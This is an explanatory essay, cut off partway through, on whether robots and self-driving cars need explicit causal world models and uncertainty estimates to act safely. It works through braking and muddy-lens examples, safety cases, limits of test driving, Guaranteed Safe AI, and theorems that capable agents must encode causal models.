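# Do robots and self-driving vehicles need explicit causal world models and a measure of their own uncertainty to act safely?

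## The claim, its terms, and what "needed" can mean

Robots and self-driving vehicles turn input from cameras, radar and other sensors into physical movement, such as steering, braking or closing a gripper. Engineers traditionally built them as a chain of hand-designed stages, with one program to detect objects, another to predict where they will go and another to plan a path. Many newer systems use end-to-end learning, in which a single network learns to turn sensor input directly into driving or motor commands, often by imitating recordings of people. These networks can perform well, but an engineer cannot simply read a network's weights to find out why it brakes, or whether it would brake on a road unlike any it was trained on. Researchers disagree about what, if anything, such a machine still needs to act safely.

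One camp holds that robots and self-driving vehicles lack a model of what causes what and a representation of how reliable their own knowledge is. *The Essential Role of Causality in Foundation World Models for Embodied AI* (Gupta, Gong and colleagues, 2024) makes the causal half of this case for robots. It argues that today's foundation models (large networks that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks) rely on correlations and fail to model physical interactions accurately. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) considers safety-critical systems in general and argues that good prediction is not enough to justify confidence in a system. According to Zou, that confidence requires representations that support explicit reasoning about assumptions, uncertainty, causal dependencies and operating limits. *Structural Causal World Models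 for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) proposes such a representation.

Advocates of scale hold the rival view that a large enough network with enough varied experience will come to act safely without anyone building in a causal model or a measure of uncertainty. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, takes a partial version of this view. It says that for a fixed architecture and computing budget, the diversity of the training data, not the structure of the model, sets the ceiling on how well a system generalises. But the paper also calls for world models to capture causal structure and represent what remains uncertain, so the two camps partly overlap.

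### World models and structural causal models

People often mean different things by "world model". World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) traces the technical sense to a loop that reinforcement learning textbooks have drawn for decades: an agent acts, the action changes the state of the world, and the agent receives a partial observation of that state and acts again. Programs now called world models output different parts of this loop. A renderer outputs images, a simulator outputs the state itself, with geometry and physics that other programs can compute on, and a planner outputs actions. A renderer's drone shot of a city can look flawless but be no use to anyone trying to drive through the streets. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (Kori and Russo, 2026) adds that the label conflates a predictor of what is likely to happen next, a compressed representation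 of raw observations, and a causal model. In the broad sense that covers all these uses, a world model is a representation, inside a system or used by its engineers, that predicts how the environment will change, usually depending on the action taken.

A structural causal model is far more specific. The University of Oxford's *Structural causal models* defines it as a set of variables, a graph with arrows from causes to effects, a noise term for each variable, and a function that computes each variable from its direct causes and its noise. A small driving model might have three variables: hazard H, braking B and collision C. The hazard influences braking and collision, and braking influences collision, so the equations are H = f(noise), B = g(H, noise) and C = h(H, B, noise). To work out the effect of an intervention, one replaces the variable's equation with a fixed value. For example, do(B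 = 1) means that somebody sets the brake from outside, whatever the hazard, while the other two equations stay the same.

### Three levels, and a braking example

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) sorts questions about the world into three levels. Association concerns what seeing one thing tells us about another. Intervention concerns what happens if we do something. Counterfactuals concern what would have happened in the same situation if we had acted differently. Pearl argues that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one.

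An invented example shows how far apart the levels can lie. A hazard, say a pedestrian stepping into the road, is present in 10% of moments. Drivers brake in 90% of hazards and in 10% of other moments. A hazard ends in collision 10% of the time with braking and 50% of the time without, and where there is no hazard there is no collision. A log of 10,000 moments then looks like this:

| | Driver braked | Driver did not brake |
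|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 900 moments, 90 collisions | 100 moments, 50 collisions |
| No hazard | 900 moments, 0 collisions | 8,100 moments, 0 collisions |
| All moments | 1,800 moments, 90 collisions (5%) | 8,200 moments, 50 collisions (0.6%) |

Half of the braking moments contain a hazard, compared with about 1.2% of the rest, so anyone who saw only the bottom row would mistakenly conclude that braking is dangerous.

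If every driver were forced to brake all the time, the same 1,000 hazards would occur, a tenth of them would end in collision, and the collision rate would be 1%. If braking were forbidden, half of them would end in collision, and the rate would be 5%. P(collision | brake), the rate among braking moments in the log, is 5%, while P(collision | do(brake)), the rate when braking is forced, is 1%. Pearl's adjustment formula recovers the 1% from the log. It takes the collision rate among braking moments separately for hazards and non-hazards, then weights each rate by how common that situation is overall, not by how common it is when people brake: 0.10 × 0.10 + 0 × 0.90 = 0.01. A planner that chose the action with fewer collisions in the bottom row would never brake, and would crash in 5% of moments, compared with 1.4% for the human drivers in the log.

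The formula assumes that the hazard is the only thing influencing both braking and collisions. That assumption did not come from the log. Pearl points out that a graph with an arrow between every pair of variables, like this one, has no testable implications. More driving data of the same kind could not reveal a common cause missing from the graph, which is why Pearl says that passive observation alone cannot yield the effects of interventions "regardless of how big the data."

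Counterfactuals require still more. Suppose a driver met a hazard, did not brake and hit a pedestrian. Would braking have prevented the collision? Suppose also that of 100 such hazards, 50 end in collision without braking and 10 with it. If those 10 are among the 50, braking would have prevented 40 of the 50 collisions, or 80%. If they are 10 different cases, perhaps skids that only braking sets off, it would have prevented all 50. Nobody can replay the same moment with and without braking, so choosing between these possibilities takes an assumption that no experiment could test, even in principle. The University of Oxford text reports that structural causal models have been criticized for this kind of assumption, and adds that most causal inference does not require it. A planner can choose its next action without answering the counterfactual question, though an accident investigator usually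 wants an answer.

Philosophers have disputed the border between the upper two levels. *Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals* (2023) recounts Maudlin's objection that the definition of an intervention already involves counterfactual reasoning. The objection may be right about the definition, but experiments still do not close the gap between 80% and 100%.

### When a learned predictor gets it right

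A network trained on driving logs can still get braking right if its input shows the hazard. It can then learn the top row of the table, where braking cuts collisions from 50% to 10%. In *Outcome-Aware Agents*, Madapathi (2026) states that, in general, the observed and interventional probabilities are equal when the model takes in the full state and the action, and nothing unobserved drives both action and outcome. The model then needs no causal machinery, only enough data covering the relevant states and actions. Such data can be scarce in driving, since unbraked hazards make up just 100 of the 10,000 moments and careful drivers would supply even fewer. Kori and Russo give essentially the same conditions and say that when these conditions fail, an action-conditioned prediction is "only a predictive conditional".

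Suppose instead that the driver saw the pedestrian through a gap that the camera missed. The hazard influences both columns of the log but is not recorded in it. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai, 2026) proves that with this structure, even the best possible predictor fitted to observational data still has some error when the agent starts to act, though the paper's setting is software agents coordinating several tools or services. In its linear case, the squared error is at least γ²‖Vμ‖², where γ is the strength of the hidden factor's influence on the outcome, V describes how the factor enters, and μ is the shift in the factor's average between observing the action and imposing it. This bound does not depend on the size of the dataset.

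Different data would help. If engineers made a simulated car brake at random, hazards would no longer influence braking, and plain counting would give 1% and 5%. Gupta and colleagues advocate causality, but they list "predictive models cannot be causal" among the misconceptions of their field. They hold that a predictor trained on active interventions can count as causal even if nobody used causal theory to build it. This is a large concession, and it moves much of the dispute from the design of the model to the source of its data.

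### Three meanings of "causal"

In the strict sense, a causal world model is a structural causal model, but authors also use "causal" for any prediction that depends on the action. Gupta and colleagues, for example, describe reinforcement learning as intrinsically causal because it has to account for the consequences of actions. A paper with "causal world model" in its title may therefore have nothing to do with structural causal models.

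The word "causal" also appears in "causal attention", a property of network architecture in which a mask makes each frame of video depend only on earlier frames (*Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control*, 2026). This is chiefly what "causal" means in *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), whose system predicts the next stretch of video and then infers the robot movements that would produce it. The mask makes practical sense because a robot in operation cannot see future frames, but it does not correct for confounding. A network could process the braking log in strict time order, with every brake before its collision, and still arrive at 5%.

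### Uncertainty, operating limits and safety cases

The other half of the claim concerns uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is chance in the world that more data will not remove. More recordings of children at kerbs would improve estimates of how often they run out, but would not settle whether a particular child will. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance that more evidence could reduce. A network trained without any examples of horse-drawn carts has little basis for predicting how one will move, and some examples would help. Self-uncertainty is a system's representation of how reliable its perception, predictions and abilities are at this moment. A car has it if, as fog thickens, it estimates that its cameras now detect pedestrians reliably only out to 40 metres and slows until it can stop within that distance.

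A vehicle can measure its own uncertainty without having causal knowledge, and vice versa. As the braking log grows, the error bar around the network's 5% estimate shrinks towards zero, while the true effect of forced braking stays at 1%. The network would then give a wrong estimate with high confidence, even for a situation it had encountered thousands of times. Conversely, a perfect causal model of traffic is little use to a car that has not detected the dirt on its lens.

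Engineers limit what a vehicle must handle by specifying its operational design domain, the conditions in which it is designed to work, such as mapped city streets below 60 km/h without snow. Distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system was trained in and those it now meets, can still occur inside that domain, for example when a new kind of electric scooter appears on the same streets. A runtime monitor checks during operation whether the system's assumptions still hold and triggers a fallback if they do not, such as pulling over when visibility drops below a set distance. Zou uses visibility to connect the two halves of the claim. A predictive model may learn that poor visibility goes with more collisions, but the people responsible for the car want to know how worsening visibility itself affects safety, which is a question about intervention.

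Those people set out their answer in a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence and stated assumptions, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. For example, part of a safety case might be the claim that the car stops in time for pedestrians at night, with track tests as evidence and the assumption that the sensors are clean and the road is dry. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, which Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes as built around a safety case that the manufacturer has to make.

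### Four questions inside "needed"

"Needed" can mean that a machine must have an explicit causal model and a measure of its own uncertainty to act safely, or that people need the machine to have them to show that it acts safely. Gupta and colleagues write mostly about the first sense and Zou about the second, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other. A car could drive for years without serious fault even though nobody could show in advance that it would. Engineers could also write a persuasive safety case around a causal model that is wrong about the road.

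Causal knowledge can be explicit, written in variables that people can read and check, or implicit, encoded in a network's weights and visible only in its behaviour or under probing. The survey *World Models* (2026) favours explicit structure because, in a representation whose parts are entangled, changing one action can disturb everything at once, so a state good enough for prediction may be useless for counterfactuals. Gupta and colleagues are more cautious about explicit structure because camera images do not arrive sorted into well-defined variables and the assumptions behind causal identification are often impossible to verify. In *Do-JEPA*, an intermediate design, Resani and Shi (2026) start a simulator twice from the same saved state, once with an action and once with a reference action, and train a network on the difference between the two futures. In a synthetic system, their method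 identified the object that the action directly affected in 99.95% of test cases.

"Robots need causal models" could mean that the robot itself must reason about causes while operating, or that its engineers must use a causal model to design it. In the second case, engineers might use a causal model of fog, detection range and stopping distance to derive a speed limit for a car, and install only the limit. The model would make the car safer even though the car does not contain it.

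Finally, the need may be constant or may arise only in unfamiliar conditions. Madapathi tested this in small artificial worlds with known equations, where a planner used a learned model to reject actions with unsafe predicted outcomes. Scores ran from 0, for a planner with the true equations, to 1, for one that assumed its actions changed nothing. With 10 variables and familiar kinds of action, the explicitly causal model scored 0.25 and the best unstructured rival 0.31, a difference within the noise. The gap was wider on actions that set two variables at once, which never occurred in training (0.18 against 0.28), and with 20 variables it was wider even on familiar actions (0.41 against 0.53). Causal structure therefore helped most with new combinations and larger systems, as its defenders would predict, but only when the model was given the right variables. When it had to learn its own variables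 from the observations, it scored 0.68 on the 10-variable worlds, worse than every unstructured rival. That result is the more worrying one for anyone who wants to put an explicit causal model in a car, because robots and cars receive their surroundings as pixels.

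## A causal world model proposed as the basis of a driving safety case

One way to avoid the problem of pixels is to let people choose the variables. Zou and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, do this in what they call structural causal world models. Such a model describes the conditions in which a vehicle or other autonomous system can operate safely, in a form that people can read and software can check. It covers the environment (such as rain), the context (such as the road's speed limit), and the state of the system itself (such as how far away its cameras can currently detect a pedestrian).

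Engineers would use the causal world model to look for hazards, derive safety requirements and design runtime monitors that catch remaining errors in the trained networks. The network that drives the car does not have to contain the model. The proposal is therefore mainly about showing that a car is safe, although a monitor built from the model would also change how the car behaves.

Zou's practical reason for wanting one shared model is that the perception software, planner, simulator, runtime monitors and safety case may each use a different interpretation of uncertainty or acceptable risk. If "heavy rain" means 10 mm an hour in the simulator but 20 in the safety case, the simulated tests do not support the claim they appear to support, and the mismatch may go unnoticed.

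A structural causal world model combines symbolic constraints, probabilities and causal links. A symbolic constraint is a rule that a car either satisfies or violates, such as "the car can always stop within the distance it can see". The probabilities describe how much conditions vary, and the causal links determine what else changes when one condition changes.

### A worked example: mud on the lens

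The model below is invented and far smaller than a manufacturer would need.

| Variable | Kind | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| Rain R (mm per hour) | Environment | depends on the weather |
| Road friction F | Environment | F = 0.8 − 0.02R |
| Speed limit L (m/s) | Context | L = 20 |
| Speed v (m/s) | System | v = L − 0.5R |
| Detection range D (m) | System | D = 80 − 2.5R + noise |
| Stopping distance S (m) | System | S = 0.5v + v²/(20F) |
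| Stopping margin M (m) | System | M = D − S |

The stopping distance is the distance travelled during half a second of reaction time plus the braking distance, with gravity rounded to 10 m/s². On a dry day the car drives at 20 m/s (72 km/h), needs 35 metres to stop and detects pedestrians at 80 metres, which leaves a margin of 45 metres. In rain of 20 mm an hour, friction halves and the detection range drops to 30 metres, but the car slows to 10 m/s and can stop in 17.5 metres, which leaves a margin of 12.5 metres.

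Now suppose mud splashes onto the camera on a dry day and cuts its range to 30 metres. This is the intervention do(D = 30). Mud on a lens does not make the road wet, so friction stays at 0.8. The car slows only for rain, so it continues at 20 m/s. It needs 35 metres to stop but can see only 30, so the margin is −5 metres.

In a log of ordinary driving, nearly all cases of a 30-metre range would occur in rain, with a margin of about 12.5 metres. A predictor that had learned only how range relates to margin would therefore rate the muddy car as safe. A network that also used speed and friction might get the answer right, but it would be extrapolating, because the log contains hardly any fast, dry driving with a 30-metre range.

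The example also shows how engineers could derive hazards from the model. They start at the margin and work backwards along the arrows, asking whether each variable could change while the others stay the same. Mud shortens the range and ice lowers friction even without rain. The design is flawed in both cases because the car's speed responds only to rain.

To fix this flaw, the car must keep M ≥ 0, which means 0.5v + v²/(20F) ≤ D. With a range of 30 metres, it may drive at no more than about 66 km/h on a dry road and 49 km/h on the wet one. Engineers can also use the inequality to set the camera's required range. To drive at 72 km/h, the car has to detect pedestrians at 35 metres on a dry road and at 60 metres when friction is 0.4.

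Accounting for variation in the detection range makes the requirement stricter. Suppose the range in heavy rain averages 30 metres, with a standard deviation of 5 metres. A margin of 12.5 metres is then 2.5 standard deviations, so the range falls short of the stopping distance about 0.6% of the time. If the safety target allows only 0.1%, the car needs an average margin of about 15.5 metres and has to slow from 36 km/h to about 32 km/h.

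A runtime monitor could compare the car's current detection range with its stopping distance and brake when the range is shorter. Shielding, the subject of a lecture at the programming conference ECOOP (2026), uses software to build a mechanism that blocks unsafe actions automatically from a safety model of the environment. The mechanism operates during both training and deployment. According to the lecture's abstract, the technique's central assumption is that an accurate world model of the environment is available. In the mud example, the monitor works only if the car detects that its range has shrunk.

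Other engineers had used causal models in similar ways. *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022) works through a causal model of reduced road friction and relates it to the data engineers should collect on roads and in simulation. In *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications*, Heyn, Mao and colleagues (2025) describe a workflow that turns prior knowledge of a system into requirements for a model and its training data, and demonstrate it on an industrial fault detector.

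### Why test driving is not enough

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, hold that testing alone is not enough for assurance. By that standard, a manufacturer could not establish that a car is safe just by driving it a very long way and counting collisions.

Suppose that collisions happen independently of one another at a constant rate of λ per kilometre. The probability of driving m kilometres without a collision is then e^(−λm). If λ is 3/m, this probability is e^(−3), or about 5%. A car with a collision rate of 3/m or higher would therefore complete a clean run of m kilometres at most 5% of the time, so a clean run excludes such rates with 95% confidence. (The exact constant is the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996.)

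If the benchmark is assumed to be one collision in 3.85 million km, engineers need three times that distance without a collision, or about 11.6 million km, to show with 95% confidence that a car does no worse. Even a car that is twice as safe as the benchmark has only a 22% chance of driving that far without a collision. If it has one collision, the distance needed for the same confidence rises to about 18.3 million km.

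Waymo's driverless fleet has driven many times this distance, but it had collisions along the way and reached it only after it had begun carrying passengers. A new manufacturer has to make its safety case before it has a fleet. A major software update raises the problem again, because the old kilometres are weak evidence of the new version's safety unless engineers can argue that the update left safety unchanged.

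Sifakis (2026) gives a stricter target in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, writing that safety-critical systems have to meet failure rates of around 10⁻⁸ per hour of operation. By the same rule, demonstrating this rate takes 300 million hours without a failure, or more than 34,000 years of continuous driving for one car.

The rule also assumes that the test kilometres resemble the kilometres the car will drive later. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, explains why this is hard to establish. Burton defines a trained system as safe if its output meets certain guarantees for every input that satisfies certain assumptions. "Detects pedestrians" is too vague for a guarantee, so engineers have to specify who counts as a pedestrian, at what distance and behind how much cover the system must detect one, and how many frames in a row it may miss. Since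 nobody can check every input, they set a minimum probability that the guarantee holds, with each input weighted by how often it occurs, which nobody knows exactly for driving.

Small errors in the weights can matter a lot. Suppose a detector misses 0.2% of pedestrians by day and 5% on rainy nights. If 1% of the test cases come from rainy nights, it misses about 0.25% overall. In a city where rainy nights supply 10% of the cases, the same detector misses 0.68%. More testing with the original mix would make the 0.25% estimate more precise but no closer to 0.68%.

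In addition to testing, Burton asks for evidence about how failures arise inside the learned component. Gaps in the training data leave a weakness in the network, an unusual input exposes it, the network gives a wrong output, and later checks fail to catch the error. Engineers can measure and address each step separately. This sequence is a causal model of the machine's errors, whereas a structural causal world model also covers the road and the weather.

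Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, recommend causal models of both the environment and the system because they allow more rigorous statements about whether a set of requirements is complete and consistent. The models can also guide testing. An engineer with the seven-variable model above knows to dirty the lens and drive on a dry test track. This test takes an afternoon and reveals a flaw that millions of kilometres driven with a clean lens might miss.

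The causal model splits one claim that is almost impossible to test into several that are easier to test. These still need statistics, so someone has to measure how detection range falls with rain, how much it varies and how often mud gets on lenses. The overall conclusion now also depends on the graph that joins the claims.

### Who vouches for the graph?

Driving data can show that the graph in the example is wrong. The graph has no arrow between detection range and speed, so the two should be unrelated among moments with equal rain. If engineers found in a log that cars with shorter detection range also drove more slowly in the same rain, they would know that the graph was missing something. But if the log was recorded in conditions without mud, the data could agree with the graph even though the graph leaves mud out, so agreement with the data cannot show that the graph is complete.

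Burton and colleagues accept this. They write that some uncertainty is inevitable because the environment and the system are so complex, and they recommend that engineers keep re-examining how strong their safety claims are. This is reasonable, but it means that a causal model can't settle the matter before deployment. The case for the model is then that it is easier to inspect than a neural network. An assessor can check whether an explicit graph includes mud, but has no obvious place to look for it in a network with a billion weights.

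Howard and Kunze (2025) report that causal models have found limited use in autonomous vehicles. One practical difficulty is that even a correct graph does not supply the equations. Any engineer knows that rain shortens a camera's range, but someone has to measure the size of the effect, such as 2.5 metres for every millimetre of rain, for each camera and probably for each kind of rain.

Size is another difficulty. A model that follows the seven variables above for ten seconds, in steps of a tenth of a second, has 700 variables. Twenty road users who can each react to any of the others add 190 pairs of possible interactions, and the set of road users changes whenever somebody turns a corner. *Extending Structural Causal Models for Autonomous Embodied Systems* (2024), an earlier version of the same work by Howard and Kunze, extends the mathematics to handle some of this. Its models consist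 of reusable modules, represent time without using more memory as time passes, and allow the set of road users to change. The paper demonstrates the extensions in two case-study architectures. The extensions solve part of the size problem but do not supply the missing equations.

Bloomfield and Rushby raise a more basic problem in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024). They agree that a system needs an accurate model of its world to act effectively. In an autonomous vehicle, however, a learned perception system builds that model as the car drives, and nobody can assure its accuracy by the standards of dependability engineering. People may have written the equation for stopping distance, but a neural network supplies the value of D. The worry applies most to runtime monitors, because hazard analysis at a desk does not depend on live camera input.

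There is also little evidence from the road. Zou and colleagues illustrate their method with driving examples that focus on hazard analysis and deriving requirements. These can show that engineers can use the method, but not that the resulting cars crash less. The whole field lacks this kind of evidence. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, surveys 163 works and concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish that a world model is safe. Errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning or later updates, and the survey sets out the measurements researchers would need to connect a model's behaviour to safety in operation.

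### Proofs about a model: Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) goes further and proposes a framework for AI systems in general. *Guaranteed Safe AI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, describes the framework's three parts. A world model predicts in numbers how the AI system's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks that, according to the world model, the proposed actions lead only to acceptable effects.

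The seven-variable model is simple enough to verify by hand. If we ignore the noise, substituting the equations into one another gives a margin of 45 − 1.625R metres, so the car can always stop in time when it rains less than about 27 mm an hour. This proof covers every rain rate in that range, including rates that no test driver has encountered. But the equations don't include mud, so the proof doesn't show that the muddy car will stop in time for a pedestrian.

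Defenders of the approach can reply that a world model need not be exact as long as its errors are on the safe side. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, has asked its research teams for ways to represent different sources of uncertainty and to "soundly over approximate" real systems, which means using a model that allows for everything the real system might do and possibly more. Such a model of the car might allow detection range to drop to 30 metres at any moment for any reason. The proof would then still hold with mud on the lens, but the car could never exceed 66 km/h, even on a clear day with a clean lens. If the model allowed the range to drop to zero, the car could not drive at all. Someone still has to decide which possibilities to leave out, which again means judging whether the model is complete enough.

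ARIA's *Funded projects* lists the teams in its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. The theory teams were to define languages in which people, and later AI systems, can write world models, specifications and proof certificates. A proof certificate is an argument that a controller combined with a world model meets its specification, written so that a computer can check it quickly. ARIA lists several of these projects as closed, including the University of Edinburgh's work on the core representation underlying safeguarded AI. Others remain active, including a University of Oxford project on the formal certification of AI agents and ULTIMATE, a University of York framework for modelling and verifying systems that involve chance.

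The programme now aims to show that "fleets of AI agents" can model and verify critical cyber and cyber-physical systems, and its open funding call is for cybersecurity. If AI agents can easily write large world models, the objection about size becomes much weaker, but it would be no easier to know whether a model of a street is complete. Completeness is easier to check for software, because the verifier can read the program being verified, while a street has no equivalent text.

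### A world model that looks for what could change the decision

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, put the world model inside the vehicle and ask for something less strict than a proof. Their running example is a left turn with no traffic signal to protect it, where something blocks part of the view. The car will most likely cross without trouble, but whether accelerating is defensible may depend on a less likely future in which a pedestrian steps out from behind the obstruction. A network trained to predict likely futures or produce realistic images can leave out this pedestrian because the case is so rare. If it does, a risk score computed afterwards cannot account for the pedestrian.

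Ma and colleagues propose a risk-informed world model, which concentrates its limited computation on futures that could change what the car should do. To test whether a future matters, they suggest removing it from the model and checking whether the ranking of the actions changes. A hidden pedestrian has to stay in the model if deleting them makes "turn now" rank above "creep forward", but the model can treat a cyclist on the far pavement coarsely if deleting the cyclist leaves the ranking unchanged. One difficulty, which the paper acknowledges, is that engineers must state where the probability of the deleted future goes.

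In one possible design, a single network learns to predict what happens next and to estimate, for each action, its value, how close it comes to a risk limit and how easily the car could recover afterwards. A memory stores near misses and the assumptions that failed in each, for use at similar junctions. The car must discard old lessons when the sensors or the traffic rules change. Before acting, the car checks whether its evidence is good enough. If it is not, the car can change its plan, creep forward for a better view, wait or give up the turn. A separate safety filter accepts, modifies or rejects the action.

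Ma and colleagues make weaker claims for causality than Zou and colleagues do. Like Kori and Russo, they warn that action-conditioned prediction does not by itself show how the world would respond to an action nobody chose. They ask engineers to state the causal assumptions behind claims about such actions and to back them, where possible, with experiments or interactive simulation, but they do not ask for complete causal identification. Their proposal therefore includes counterfactual comparison and a measure of epistemic uncertainty, but not a full structural causal model.

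Ma and colleagues acknowledge that better calibrated probabilities will not reveal a hazard for which the model has no variable. A car's predictions made with 80% confidence could be right 80% of the time even if its model had no variable for mud. They propose checking at runtime whether critical assumptions still hold. This would catch a muddy lens only if somebody had listed a clean lens among the assumptions, so a form of the objection to the causal graph applies here too.

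The risk-informed world model is so far a research direction without experimental results. The paper suggests ways to evaluate one, such as counting how often it accepts an unsafe action and how often it defers unnecessarily. Both counts are needed because a car that always waits would do perfectly on the first. Ma and colleagues also point out that repeated waiting can cause deadlock or provoke other drivers into behaving less predictably.

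### Sifakis on joining learning to structured knowledge

Sifakis, a computer scientist at the Verimag laboratory in France, argues for a wider combination of neural networks and structured knowledge. In Sifakis's view, neural networks have largely solved the problem of perception, since machines can now pick out a pedestrian on a crowded street, but machines still lack a reliable way to reason about what they perceive. Sifakis proposes an architecture built around a long-term memory of structured knowledge. Perception updates this memory, and planning and decision-making draw on it. For example, a network might recognise a stopped school bus, while the memory supplies the rule about passing one. The system's state covers both the outside world and the system itself, so it would include the condition of the system's own sensors.

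A world model alone would not satisfy Sifakis either, because it can predict what might happen after each action but cannot determine which outcomes are acceptable or how to trade one goal against another. Guaranteed Safe AI uses a safety specification for this, and structural causal world models use symbolic constraints for part of it.

Sifakis calls the hope that reasoning will emerge from scale a "technically unfounded gamble". The main support for this in driving is the claim that AI components alone cannot currently guarantee failure rates near 10⁻⁸ per hour. That is a good reason to doubt that anyone can show such a rate in advance, as is the 34,000 years of test driving needed to demonstrate it. It does not follow that a learned driver cannot be safe enough in practice.

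Sifakis also describes a growing interest in moving from end-to-end systems towards modular ones, although many newer driving systems have moved towards end-to-end designs. Sifakis acknowledges that the hybrid approach has a weak point, since engineers still have to link what a network has learned to symbolic knowledge seamlessly and reliably. Bloomfield and Rushby say that assurance fails at this same link.

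### What the safety standards ask for

Three documents guide much of this work for road vehicles, and none of them requires a structural causal model. ISO 21448 covers cars that are unsafe although nothing in them has broken, for instance because a camera works poorly in low sun. According to Burton, it requires quantitative acceptance criteria for each safety goal, and validation targets that engineers can use to argue that they have met those criteria. Engineers applying the standard reason causally in an everyday sense, by identifying which conditions trigger a weakness and how that leads to a hazard. They can do this in words and diagrams, without writing an equation for each variable. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification, covers the AI components of road vehicles and calls for an argument, supported by evidence, that they are safe enough.

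UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is built around the safety case. *Safety, Verification, Certification, and Formal Methods for AI/ML-Based Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, an online technical overview, explains that the standard requires developers to show that their chosen approach is adequate for the risk, instead of prescribing integrity levels as older standards do. The overview considers this well suited to systems that use world models, because developers can construct their own argument instead of forcing a learned component into a fixed process. A manufacturer could therefore base its safety case on a structural causal world model, or it could leave causal models out and argue from track tests, simulation and fleet data.

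## Theorems that capable agents must encode a causal model

Several theorems from 2024 onwards imply that any system that performs well enough in enough different situations encodes a causal model of its surroundings, even if nobody built one in. A car might therefore contain a causal model even if its manufacturer left causal models out of the safety case. If these theorems covered vehicles, engineers would not have to choose between causal models and learning, because sufficiently successful learning would produce the causal model.

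The idea dates back at least to 1970, when Conant and Ashby published the good regulator theorem. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) points out that the theorem shows only that some optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state, which means that it always responds to the same state in the same way. A heater that is always on meets that description, but it isn't a model of the house. This result is much weaker than the usual reading of the theorem, that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it.

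### Agents, shifts and regret

Richens and Everitt, both at Google DeepMind, prove a result much closer to the popular reading. They describe a task with a causal influence diagram, which is a causal graph (with probabilities for each variable given its direct causes) plus a decision node D and a utility node U. The agent chooses D, and the arrows into D come from the variables the agent can observe before choosing. U is a score that the agent tries to make as high as possible on average. A policy is a rule for choosing D.

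In an invented example, a sign in front of a bridge can light up to warn of ice or stay dark. Frost occurs on 30% of nights. Ice forms on 80% of frosty nights and, because of a leaking pipe, on 10% of other nights, so the bridge is icy on 31% of nights. The utility is 1 if the sign matches the state of the bridge and 0 otherwise. The sign has no sensor, so no arrows lead into D.

The regret δ of a policy is how far its expected utility falls below that of the best policy. On ordinary nights the best policy is to keep the sign dark, which is right 69% of the time. Keeping it always lit is right 31% of the time, so that policy's regret is 0.38.

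The theorem models distribution shifts as local interventions. A local intervention changes a variable by a fixed rule that depends only on that variable's own value, for example by forcing frost every night, written do(F = 1), or by lowering every temperature by five degrees. Rules that depend on other variables are excluded, because making frost depend on ice, for instance, would mean assuming something about the graph that the theorem is supposed to recover. A shift can also be a mixture, which applies one local intervention with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. The agent is told which shift or mixture applies and must choose a policy without retraining.

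The theorems rest on two main assumptions. The first is that the decision does not change the environment in ways that affect the utility, which holds here because lighting the sign does not melt ice. The second is that the best policy differs between at least two possible environments. If keeping the sign dark were always best, a sign could perform perfectly without encoding anything about frost.

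### Recovering the graph from the agent's choices

Suppose an observer knows the list of variables and the utility function but not the graph or the probabilities. The observer can only ask what the agent would do under a given shift.

Under do(F = 1), a perfect agent lights the sign. The observer then looks for a shift that reverses this choice, such as do(I = 0), which keeps the bridge free of ice, for example by heating it. Next, the observer mixes the two, forcing frost with probability q and heating the bridge otherwise. If forced frost produces ice with unknown probability p, the mixture produces ice with probability pq. Lighting the sign is then right with probability pq and leaving it dark is right with probability 1 − pq, so the best action changes at pq = ½. The observer tries many values of q and finds that the agent switches at q = 0.625, so p = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

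In general, the switching point is q_crit = 1/(1 − ΔE/ΔU). ΔE is the advantage of lighting the sign over leaving it dark under forced frost (0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6), and ΔU is the same advantage on the heated bridge (0 − 1 = −1). These values again give q_crit = 1/1.6 = 0.625.

The observer next prevents frost and mixes this shift with do(I = 1), which puts ice on the bridge. The agent now switches at about 0.556, which implies a 10% chance of ice without frost. Since forcing and preventing frost lead to different amounts of ice, frost must be a cause of ice. If ice caused frost instead, the bridge would be icy on 31% of nights in both cases. A log of ordinary nights couldn't show the direction of causation, because a model in which ice causes frost can reproduce the same frequencies exactly.

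The observer still needs to know how often frost occurs. Mixing the unaltered weather with do(I = 1) gives a switch at about 0.725, which means ice on 31% of nights. Given the 80% and 10%, frost must occur on 30% of nights. The general proof works backwards in the same way, from the direct causes of the utility to their causes, until it covers every variable upstream of the utility.

Richens and Everitt state three theorems about this setting:

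- Theorem 1 concerns perfect agents. From the optimal policies π*_σ(d | pa_D) under every mixture σ of local interventions, one can identify the graph G and the joint distribution P over all ancestors of U. (Here pa_D means the values that the agent observes.)
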